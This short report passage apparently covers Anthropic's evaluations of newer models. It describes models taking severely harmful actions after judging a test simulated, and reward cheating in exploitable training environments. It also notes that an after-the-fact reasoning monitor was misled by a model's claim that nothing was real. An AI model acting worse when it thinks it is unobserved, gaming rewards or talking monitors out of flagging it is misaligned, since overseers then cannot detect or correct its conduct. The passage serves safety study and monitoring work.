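The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the newer models' improvement. Anthropic also believes that removing exploitable training environments helped. Removing them is the most direct remedy because it takes away the reward for cheating whichever training method is used, but someone has to find the exploit first.

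Monitoring can catch some of the bad behaviour that training doesn't remove. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Web agents' confident claims of success similarly mislead model judges. When Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers on the actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents tested. These classifiers also flag a lot of legitimate security work, so Anthropic switches them off for exercises like these.
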